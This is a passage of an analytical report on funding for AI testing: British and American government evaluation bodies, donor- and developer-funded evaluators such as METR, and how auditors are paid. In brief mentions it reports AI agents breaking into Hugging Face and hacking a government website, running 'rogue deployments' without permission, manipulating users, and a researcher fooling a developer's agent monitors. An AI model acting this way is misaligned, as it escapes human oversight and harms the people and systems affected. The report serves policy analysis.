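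On October 24, 2026, four days before the annual Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. The Treasury did not say which years the money covers. The institute's annual budget would rise to £90 million if the money were spread over the four years of the existing plan, or £100 million if it were spread over the last three. If the institute had to spend it all in one year, that year's budget would be £180 million. The increase could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 200%. The Treasury did say that a £23 million grant to the AI Economics Institute, a different body, covers three years, but it would be a guess to apply the same period to the £120 million.

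If the increase is £40 million a year and the extra tests remove 1 per cent of the harm that AI would otherwise do in Britain, the spending breaks even when that harm is at least £4 billion a year, or about £60 per person. AI incidents have not visibly cost Britain nearly that much so far, though one successful attack on the banks could. The 1 per cent is a guess, and the true figure might be zero, because a test prevents harm only if a developer or a minister acts on the result.

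### What else was in the package

Only £415 million of the £621 million on the Treasury's list is listed under AI security. The other £206 million includes £120 million to invest in British AI companies and buy their products, £18 million for a chip-design academy, £30 million for local partnerships to spread the use of AI, and a £15 million prize. Some of the purchases will concern AI security, but about a third of what Reuters called AI security funding was mainly industrial policy. This resembles the old plans that American officials relabelled as homeland security.

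The Budget added another body, a National Agentic Security Unit. Professional Security reported that the unit would investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

| Recipient | New money | Task |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing models, research and technical standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million, plus up to £200 million in model credits | Using AI to detect biological threats |
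| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million | Preparing for priority diseases |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Using AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents in cyber defence |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigating and responding to rogue agents |

Professional Security also reported £154 million for cyber defences, which may include the vulnerability centre and the Cyber Shield. The institute gets about a quarter of the new security money, based on the figures in the table.

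Ministers put the vulnerability centre in the National Cyber Security Centre and gave the rogue-agent work to a new unit rather than to the institute, whose staff already study how such agents behave. This counts against the idea that the institute designed the package for its own benefit, since it would then have wanted the rogue-agent unit for itself. But dividing the work may make the spending as a whole harder to reverse, because each new body will have staff, contractors and a minister who announced it.

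The model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic are for the biosecurity lab, not the institute that tests their models, so the companies are not paying their own auditor. A conflict of interest is still possible, because the same government will decide whether to publish test results that could embarrass the two companies, and their gift to it is worth more than the institute's entire funding increase. The gift costs the companies less than £200 million, because credits at list price include their profit, and because the lab will probably keep paying for their models after the credits run out if it has built its work around them.

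### Ten, eleven or fifteen million dollars

The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Published figures for CAISI's budget differ by half, and people also confuse it with NIST's budget for all AI work.

| Figure | What it covers |
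|---|---|
| $10 million | The most Congress allowed the centre for fiscal year 2026 |
| $11 million | The "base" to which NIST added its request for 2027 |
| $15 million | The $10 million, plus half of a two-year loan of $10 million |
| $55 million or $56 million | All of NIST's AI work in 2026 |
| $27 million or $28 million | The administration's request for the centre for 2027 |

The $10 million comes from the statement that accompanied the 2026 appropriation. Federal Budget IQ quotes it as giving "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million of that to CAISI. Congress set a minimum for NIST's AI research but capped the amount for CAISI, which tests frontier models.

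NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists a base of $11 million for the centre but doesn't explain the extra $1 million. NIST may have added the money itself, because the $56 million it lists for all its AI work is $1 million above the minimum Congress set.

The $15 million figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants the centre to grow. It includes $5 million from a federal fund for modernising technology, half of a $10 million loan spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The figure is a fair estimate of what the centre could spend in 2026, but not of its regular budget. If Congress only extends the 2026 appropriation into 2027, the centre could have a third less to spend than in 2026, while the models it tests become more dangerous.

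The centre's 2027 budget request is reported as either $27 million or $28 million, depending on how an inflation adjustment is counted. NIST asked for $73 million for all its AI work, $17 million more than in 2026. About $16 million of the increase was for the centre, and the rest was an inflation adjustment for the whole AI programme. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) counts the full $17 million as the centre's, which gives $28 million. The formal request and the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) give $27 million, which is probably the better figure.

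The increase would pay for 34 new posts, which would cost about $5 million in the first year. Most of the rest would go on contracts, equipment and services. NIST had 93 posts for all its AI work in 2026 but did not say how many belonged to the centre. IFP estimates that each person costs about $350,000, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people if the centre spent nothing on computing.

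NIST promised to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase, and four without it. The first four reports would cost about $2.8 million each if they used the whole base budget, and the next four would cost $4 million each. By 2029 the gap in cost per report would almost close, because the increase would pay for seven extra reports. Congress can use the cost per report to bargain over the budget, but the number of reports is a poor measure of protection, since one report on a model that can design a pathogen is worth more than ten on models that can't.

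The centre was to grow because the White House had made AI a priority, so it is hard to present this request as an agency seeking more money for itself. A year earlier, NIST (2025) had requested no increases. For 2027, the administration asked for more money for only one NIST programme, AI, while proposing to cut the agency's total budget by 54 per cent, mostly by dropping one-time projects that Congress had chosen. Quantum science would have lost about a third of its budget.

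### What Congress has done with the request

By June 16, 2026, House appropriators had proposed $725.4 million for NIST's laboratory programmes, slightly less than the administration wanted. The totals Gates and Szakal presented do not show the centre's share. In November the centre's allocation was still $10 million. Another extension of the old budget in December would leave its appropriation unchanged.

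A law can also authorise spending, which permits a programme and may name a sum, but the money arrives only if Congress then appropriates it. On June 25 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called the bill's figure "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman also wanted a higher figure but worried about endangering the bill.

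In Niskanen's model, the agency knows what its work costs and hides this from the sponsor. Here, the centre's strongest supporter in Congress proposed multiplying its budget by ten and admitted that he didn't know what the work would cost. That uncertainty was a reason to postpone the decision, and the centre got nothing, though a sponsor who doesn't know the cost could also easily spend too much.

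The $100 million has since reappeared in a bill from the summer, which would give the centre that amount each year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper report of November 24. The report said Obernolte hoped to pass the bill before the new Congress met on January 3, 2027. The bill appears to be the FRONTIER Act, a broader AI safety bill he had written with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. But Democrats had just won both houses, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on December 1 that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Even if it became law, Congress would have to vote for the money separately.

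### No director and no published tests

AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, published on November 8, 2026, reports that the government hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Other staff have left. The centre suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

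Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked by the White House to report informally to one of the White House's offices. Their claim fits an earlier CNA article, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which on October 12 relayed a story in The Information that three senior officials would move there. The three would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months before to help run the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

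Critics told AP that the White House might change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a White House that controls the results has less to fear from a well-funded tester. AP did not report who had stopped publication or why. Somebody may have held the reports back to hide bad results or keep dangerous details secret, or there may have been no permanent director to approve them.

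Whatever the reason, the halt undermines the centre's case for more money. The administration had asked Congress for $5 million for research and published evaluations, and NIST had proposed measuring success by the number of published reports. Officials who wanted a larger budget would have had good reason to publish in 2026, when frightening results were easy to find, so the halt suggests that such officials were not in control.

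### Threat, shock or lobbying?

| Date | Incidents and new models | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | | £240 million over four years | New name and mandate |
| January 2026 | | | Congress agrees on up to $10 million |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | | Administration requests $27 million |
| June 2026 | | | House committee backs authorising $20 million a year |
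| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | | |
| September 2026 | News that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website | | |
| October 2026 | PHP flaws | Additional £120 million | White House plans to take three senior officials |
| November 2026 | | | Allocation still $10 million |

In Britain the threat grew for more than a year while the planned budget stayed flat, and then the budget jumped. That looks like a response to a shock. The incidents at developers that AFP mentioned are the more likely trigger, since the decision to set up a unit for rogue agents makes little sense without them. The PHP shutdown came only two days before the announcement, too late to have prompted six new programmes. But a government that follows the threat and reviews its plans once a year will also produce sudden jumps, so one jump isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.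 Whether the budget falls again after a few quiet years would be better evidence.

British officials make funding bids in private, so it is unknown how hard the institute pressed for the money. Its published findings would have helped its case, but ministers could also draw on what companies had disclosed. Hugging Face reported the attack on its systems, and the developers admitted incidents that made their products look dangerous.

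The United States faced the same threat and shock as Britain, but the centre's regular budget has not changed. The request for $27 million can't be a response to either, because the administration prepared it before the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5, as IFP points out. Those models could carry out large cyberattacks with little human help. IFP says that the White House then hastily set up a task force, that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve summoned the heads of banks, and that CISA still lacked access to Mythos weeks later. The alarm led to meetings and bills. In September some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

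The centre's allies lobbied openly. In April Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and 25 other organisations asked House appropriators to raise NIST's AI funding above the previous year's $55 million, including the centre's $10 million, but did not name a sum. The signatories included AI safety groups, two universities, the software company Workday and a software trade association. Some of them do the kind of research that NIST might pay for. They wrote much more about American leadership and competitiveness than about danger, presumably because they thought this would persuade a Republican Congress. Their request therefore does not fit well with the complaint that such groups frighten the public for money.

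IFP, which also signed the letter, has made the most detailed funding case, calling for at least $84 million a year. It listed the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the commerce secretary had given the centre, then estimated the staff needed for each with help from members of leading evaluation organisations. The tasks account for $52 million, and support staff, computing and contracts account for the rest. A minimal version would cost $26 million, close to the administration's request. Readers can check IFP's method, but the people it consulted work in the field that would grow, and IFP assumes that every task on the list is worth doing.

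IFP's plan could also turn a temporary need into a permanent budget. IFP expects the centre to need most of its engineers at the start, because a finished test can run for many years before it needs a major update. It then expects the centre to move them to new priorities, such as running the tests, rather than let them go. That may be sensible, and tests may go out of date much faster than IFP assumes.

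IFP appears to overstate what the United States would spend on testing if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does. IFP puts the figure at $850 million a year, but the federal government spends only about four times as much as the British government, and four times Britain's £60 million is about $320 million. Even that is more than 30 times what the centre receives.

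OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company may sincerely want a stronger tester. It may also prefer a friendly federal tester to 50 sets of state rules, particularly as the draft law that Obernolte and Trahan prepared in the summer would have overridden many state AI laws. Sponsors should be as wary of this kind of support as of an agency's own claims, because a testing agency can become less independent as it grows with the industry's help.

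All this pressure failed to raise the centre's appropriation in 2026, probably partly because of how American budgets are set. A British chancellor with a majority in Parliament can announce money in October and expect to get it, whereas an American agency starts asking more than a year before the money arrives and keeps last year's budget if Congress can't agree. Keeping last year's budget could preserve an excess in the port example, but it leaves the centre short of money.

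The new Congress may be more willing to fund the centre. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combines fear of dangerous models with anger about electricity bills, so the result shows demand for action but not necessarily for tests. If the money comes in 2027, public demand will explain it at least as well as lobbying by the centre's allies, who asked for it before the election without success.

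### Who changed the mission?

Both bodies began with "Safety" in their names and dropped the word within two years. In March 2024 the British government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* referred to the AI Safety Institute and said its goal was to test the most advanced AI systems. Ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025. In October 2026 the Treasury described much the same work, with technical standards alongside the testing and research. The new name signalled less interest in matters such as bias, but the main task survived, so this is at most mild mission drift.

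The American changes went further. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the change to CAISI in June 2025 and turned the centre towards national security and foreign AI. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed five areas of work for the centre. The first was supporting the adoption of AI throughout the American economy, followed by promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Only one of the five, the secure deployment of American AI, is close to what most people would call safety testing, though the 2027 request includes tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats. By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. Obernolte's bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

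Wallsten described the old AI Safety Institute as dismantled. Lewis would not have counted it as terminated, because it stayed in the same agency and kept some of its functions. The government now wants to spend more on it than before. It is better described as an organisation whose sponsor has changed its purpose. A commerce secretary chose the new mandate, and the latest name comes from a president's vocabulary. A budget request that mentions market "dominance" and free speech was certainly written to please the White House. Officials may have welcomed the changes as a way to survive under a new administration, but there is no sign that they went looking for new work.

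Under its new remit, the centre is supposed to find flaws in American models and also help them dominate the world market, a conflict the old remit did not create. An official who discovers that a leading American model can help someone make a pathogen has reason to wonder which duty his superiors care about more, and more money would not resolve that doubt.

Legislators want to add further duties. According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a proposal by Senator Mark Warner would have NIST lead the testing and verification of AI models. Other proposals would create a separate AI safety agency. If Congress gives this work to the existing centre, its staff will have to supply evidence for orders that could cost a developer billions of dollars, and the developer's lawyers will examine every test.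 A budget of $10 million would be far too small for this work, and officials would be right to ask for more even if they also stood to gain.

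## Outside evaluators of AI and who pays them

While Congress held the American government's testing centre to $10 million, donors promised about $71 million in six months to METR, a nonprofit that does similar work with about 35 employees. Money for outside testing can therefore grow quickly without government funding. Some critics say donors pay evaluators like METR to find danger. Others say evaluators are lenient with developers because they depend on those companies for fees or access to models.

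### Donations, fees and free tokens

METR began inside another nonprofit and became independent in 2023. It tests what AI agents can do on their own and whether developers would catch them misbehaving. It spent $8.2 million in 2024, and 99.7 per cent of its revenue came from contributions, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. METR told donors in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. METR's *Updates* announced $71 million in commitments in August 2026, nearly five times that total. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles the $71 million to get a yearly rate of $142 million, but the commitments may cover several years, so METR's annual budget is probably much smaller.

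METR lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and people at the trading firm Jane Street among its donors. Britain's AI Security Institute also funds it, and it has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, but they give it large numbers of free tokens, the units in which they charge for using a model. METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker had used about $600,000 of its free credits over three weeks that year. METR had not noticed, partly because its own tests use so many tokens. That rate comes to more than $10 million a year. If METR's own use is close to that, its free tokens are worth more at list prices than everything it spent in 2024.

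Other evaluators sell their services. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, raised $80 million in 2025 from investors who will expect developers' fees to repay them. LMArena is the clearest case of an evaluator paid by the companies it evaluates. It ranks models by how useful people find them and sells evaluations to developers whose models it ranks. LMArena (2026) reports that its sales reached a rate of more than $30 million a year within four months. Developers want to know how useful their models are, but they have less reason to pay someone to find grounds for delaying a release. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that safety evaluation therefore needs support from governments, through grants or through laws that use the results.

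Donations are less steady than sales. Redwood Research, which tests whether safety methods work, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It still spent $2.9 million in 2024. Charities often record a grant for several years' work in the year a donor promises it, so the fall may be less alarming than it looks. Other groups have grown, including the research group Epoch AI. Its *Funders* shows that Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave it $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026.

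### The "doomer industrial complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. He claimed that "propaganda money" from a few billionaires had reshaped the debate (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). His main source was Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups and counted more than $1 billion in donations to study or reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. She traced much of it to four donors: Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud.

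Evaluation budgets could sustain themselves even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose a donor sincerely believes that AI could kill everyone. He funds a laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities, an advocacy group that wants the tests to be compulsory, and a programme for journalists who write about the results. Each grantee can cite the others as independent support, although they all depend on one donor's judgement. If the tests found little danger, all of them would probably lose their grants. Leicht, who wants evaluations to succeed, describes a similar overlap in which many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for evaluations, so the campaigners are in effect asking for their sister organisations' funding to continue.

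Two of the donors, Moskovitz and Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and rules that suited Anthropic could make its shares more valuable. In September 2026 the blogger Kevin Bass alleged that money from Moskovitz's Anthropic shares reached METR through his foundations. Protos, which did not verify this, cites a Forbes estimate that the donated stake is at most 0.8 per cent of the company, or more than $7 billion at its May valuation. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. METR doesn't list his foundations among its donors, but it does list money recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs. Tallinn has therefore probably helped to pay for an organisation that examines a company he invested in.

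Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about philanthropy, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the dangers the billionaires talk about. If the donors' money had shaped public opinion, the public would probably share their fears. Sacks's evidence for the campaign's success was a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. But the two countries differ in many ways besides the size of their safety charities, and those differences could also explain the gap.

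METR's first large grant also came from outside the circle that Weiss-Blatt describes. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) reports that METR received about $17 million of a $38 million award shared with RAND, a research organisation. The group behind the award includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott (RAND, 2024).

Events in 2026 also weakened Sacks's case. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the administration, which had mocked "doomers", began to consider reviewing new models before release after Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed how well it could hack. The columnist is engaged to an Anthropic employee, but he was describing officials who had no safety grants to protect. Sacks has interests of his own, since he invests in technology companies and has launched a political fund for AI.

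Sacks separately accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear to win rules that only it can easily follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies that many of the rules it supports exempt smaller companies (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). Readers can check this against the bills. An exemption protects start-ups but does little for a company just too large to qualify, which needs the same legal work as Anthropic and has less revenue to pay for it.

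### What a billion dollars can prove

Weiss-Blatt's total is less impressive when broken down. In a post that *Test Information Space* preserves, she adds $665 million for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, to each of two summaries of public data, one of $500 million and one of $883 million. The institute accounts for between 43 and 57 per cent of the total. Its money came from a single gift of cryptocurrency from Buterin in 2021, according to EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders*, which puts the institute's grants at little more than $25 million. Much of the total had therefore apparently not reached the other groups on Weiss-Blatt's map.

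The rest accumulated over years and paid for technical research as well as campaigns. For comparison, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, or about a billion a week. The safety groups are small beside the industry they worry about, but that doesn't mean they spend their money well.

Critics have since cited a much larger figure, $37.8 billion in pledges. This matches an estimate in *Who Funds the Watchdogs* of what Anthropic's seven founders would give if they donated 80 per cent of their wealth, as they have promised. The sum depends on the value of their shares, and the founders have not named any recipients. It is still a better reason for concern than the original billion, because if 1 per cent of it went to outside evaluators, they would receive $378 million from the founders of a company they examine. That is more than five times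 what METR raised.

A funding total can show that several groups share a sponsor, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary or that the recipients caused the money to grow. METR raised its $71 million between February and August 2026, when Mythos appeared and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so donors may have been responding to those events.

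Evaluators' published findings are better evidence of whether they inflate the threat. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the organisation's first Frontier Risk Report, which covered the most capable internal models at four developers. METR concluded that the developers' agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. An organisation that wanted only to cause alarm would have left out the second finding. But METR added that sturdier rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months, so the reassuring finding did little to weaken the case for funding METR.

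### Too alarming or too mild?

A developer that pays its evaluator can switch to a more lenient one the next year. Suppose an evaluator earns £2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a harsh report carries a 30 per cent chance of losing the contract, its expected cost to the evaluator is £3 million. A lenient report might carry a 5 per cent chance of a scandal that costs the evaluator £20 million, an expected cost of £1 million, so the evaluator does better by being lenient. If the law barred the developer from changing evaluators for five years, a harsh report would no longer carry the £3 million expected cost.

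*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. It also calls for an urgent search for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

Refusing fees doesn't remove the problem, because a company can still withdraw an evaluator's access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side" (Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers much the same access as its own risk staff and gave up its right to block their publications, apart from narrow categories such as customer data. But evaluators on the lowest of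 Anthropic's three access tiers still need its permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but that comparison is too favorable because a bank can't remove its inspectors.

Leicht argues that developers don't always want mild results, because a finding that a model can hack or scheme also suggests that it is very capable, which is good publicity. Journalists like such findings too. Worried donors and ambitious developers may therefore both prefer dramatic results in tests of what a model can do. Their interests conflict when an evaluator finds that a company's safeguards have failed or that the company should delay a release. The donor would take this as proof that the money was well spent, while the developer would lose sales.

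Even a biased report is useful if the reader knows which way the examiner leans. Suppose one model in five is dangerous. An examiner paid by developers flags 40 per cent of dangerous models and 2 per cent of safe ones, while one paid by worried donors flags 95 per cent of dangerous models and 30 per cent of safe ones.

| Who pays the examiner | Chance that the model is dangerous after a warning | Chance that it is dangerous after a clean report |
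|---|---|---|
| Developers | 83% | 13% |
| Worried donors | 44% | 2% |

An evaluator is more believable when its findings run against the incentives its funding creates, as when one paid by developers warns of danger or one paid by donors reassures. A sponsor that can afford both kinds should hire both. METR is harder to place because it depends on donors for money and on developers for access, and those pressures may not cancel out. It has published weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, which a timid evaluator would have avoided doing.

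Some campaigners who want to stop the development of superintelligent AI think evaluators do harm no matter who pays them. They argue that testing makes outsiders prove a model is dangerous, when developers should have to prove it is safe. They also say testing takes money and talent away from the campaign for binding laws. Defenders reply that legislators find it easier to require tests that already exist. Both sides could be right at different times. Testing helps legislators if they go on to pass a law, but if they don't, each alarming result that changes nothing makes the next one easier to ignore, as Leicht fears.

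Outside tests have sometimes led a developer to change its model. Founders Pledge, a charity that funds the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that FAR.AI's testers found that Google's Gemini would try to manipulate users into endorsing mass violence. Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

### When the law requires an audit

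A legal requirement for audits can make auditors' uncertain income permanent. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California is to keep a register of auditors. If five developers each had to buy a £4 million audit every year, auditors would collect £20 million a year whatever they found, even after several quiet years. The legislature would not pay for the audits from its own budget, so it would have little reason to ask whether £4 million was too much. The developers would ask, but the public would have good reason to distrust their answer because they would be the ones paying.

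The people who design such laws often stand to gain from them. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists among its authors employees of METR, Apollo Research, SaferAI, the AI Underwriting Company and UL Solutions, all of which could sell audits or related services or win grants to provide them. The paper recommends that governments require audits of AI they buy and create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", whose standards would need government approval. Evaluators themselves would set up a programme to accredit auditors. The paper discloses its authors' employers. People who have tried to examine an AI company are the obvious ones to ask how to do it, but a legislature should get a second opinion on how much auditing it needs.

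The paper's scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" shows how demand could grow. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which is the best of current practice, for frontier AI in general. They recommend the second, which requires more access to confidential information, for the leading companies. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so Brundage and colleagues want governments, donors and developers to pay for research to make them so. Moving to higher levels may be justified as models become more dangerous, but the recommendations contain no comparable plan for returning to lower ones if the danger shrinks.

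California's SB 1047 would have required outside audits of large AI developers. Dan Hendrycks, who leads a safety nonprofit, helped draft the bill while he was involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Leicht says that this conflict of interest was eventually resolved, but that the bill arguably lost a lot of support because of it. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

The European Union instead gave the job of evaluating AI to a public body, the AI Office, which can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and test the models itself or through outside experts. The Office is part of the European Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to fine these companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such fines normally go into the EU's general budget, so the Office has no budgetary reason to seek them, unlike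 American police when they seize cash.

The Future of Life Institute lobbied for rules on general-purpose models, while the French developer Mistral lobbied against them. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules with codes of conduct. The resulting regulator, the AI Office, has strong powers but, by many accounts, too few people. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but part of their work was promoting AI in Europe. Founders Pledge says the Office "lacks the capacity" to enforce the safety standards. It has given $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for tests of manipulation, and FAR.AI's tests are intended for the Office's use. Founders Pledge raises money to fill this gap, so it has a reason to stress it. Still, it is odd for donors to pay for a regulator's tests when the EU could pay for them itself, and the arrangement is easy for the donors' critics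 to attack.

### What happened after Enron

American financial auditing has already faced most of these problems. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for auditing it and $27 million for other work in one recent year. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act the next year. The Act stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audited, made independent directors responsible for hiring them, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect their work. Brundage and colleagues modeled their auditor of auditors on this board. Companies still paid their own auditors, but managers could no longer reward a friendly auditor with a consulting contract.

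Section 404 of the Act created new work by making managers assess their company's internal controls, the checks that prevent errors and fraud in its accounts, and making the auditor examine those controls too. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, expected the managers' part to cost an average of about $91,000 a company. After the first year, an association of finance executives surveyed its members and found an average total cost of around $4.4 million. The survey covered mostly large companies and included the auditors' fees, and the executives wanted the rule relaxed, but the regulator's estimate would still look far too low in a fairer comparison.

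The Act said little about how thorough the new audits had to be. The oversight board set a demanding standard in 2004, and auditors had good reason to exceed it, because they could bill clients for the extra hours and risked a bad inspection or a lawsuit if they tested too few controls. An official who keeps a useless airport security measure has a similar reason to be cautious but isn't paid extra for it.

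In 2007 the board replaced the standard. The new one required auditors to start with the controls whose failure could cause a serious error in the accounts, let them rely more on others' work, and dropped a separate opinion on how managers had assessed the controls. A later survey by the Securities and Exchange Commission found that the average cost of complying with Section 404 fell from about $2.9 million to $2.3 million. Some of this drop would have happened anyway, as companies and auditors grew used to the work. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted small companies from the outside audit of controls, which had cost them more in proportion to their size.

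Costs jumped and then fell only part of the way back, which resembles a ratchet, but some lasting cost was to be expected because Congress had meant to impose a lasting duty. The excess shrank because the companies that paid for the audits complained loudly and a public board could rewrite the standard without repealing the law. Illinois will need a similar way to revise what an AI audit must contain. The complaints there would come from developers, and a regulator would have to work out which were about waste and which were about audits exposing their failings.

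### Why audits multiply

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, offered a more pessimistic theory in *The Audit Society* (1997). He thought audits had spread through British hospitals, universities and local government because they reassured people, whether or not they found anything out. The quality of teaching or medical care is hard to inspect directly, so auditors inspect the organisation's system for controlling it, and organisations learn to produce the paperwork that makes the system easy to inspect. When an audit misses a disaster, people blame the auditor or the standard and ask for more auditing, so demand can grow after a failure as well as after a success.

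The theory fits AI well. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's governance and safety decisions as well as its models, because a safe model in a careless company can still cause harm. They are right, but checking whether a committee met is easier than checking whether a model is deceiving its testers. They also warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

One weakness of Power's argument is that it can explain almost any increase in auditing, including a sensible one. A sponsor can partly test the argument by asking how often auditors find something the company did not want to hear. The METR researcher who disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors was testing the monitors themselves, so Anthropic could not have passed by showing him a policy document.

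### Days instead of weeks

In 2026 evaluators had more work than they could do well. Some told Axios in July that developers now gave them days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. Several testers often had to share one connection to a model, with limited use. Larger tests also need more computing, which has become expensive. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, described a request for a harder hacking test based on unpublished flaws. Each flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. The sellers' other customers include the Russian and North Korean governments.

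More money would help with the computing and the flaws, but not with the short deadlines, which developers set. It also can't quickly produce more experts. METR's chief executive said the organisation was short of talent rather than money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* If each of its 35 or so employees cost $500,000 a year, the $71 million would cover them all for four years. American states had a similar problem after 2001, when most of their new preparedness money sat unspent.

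METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, about twice what its best-paid staff earned in 2024. Niskanen's critics might see this as slack that employees were taking for themselves. Competition for staff is a likelier reason, since the same people could work for the developers. But if the number of qualified testers hardly changes, doubling donations may mostly raise the same people's pay or move them from one evaluator to another. Training new testers would take longer and attract less attention, but it would increase testing more.

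## What AI developers spend on their own safety and security

The developers that compete with METR for staff also test and protect their own models, and they have far more money to do it. No leading developer publishes audited figures over time for its safety or security spending. Anthropic had to describe its finances in detail when it prepared to go public in 2026, but its draft prospectus did not disclose its spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

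### What the companies disclose

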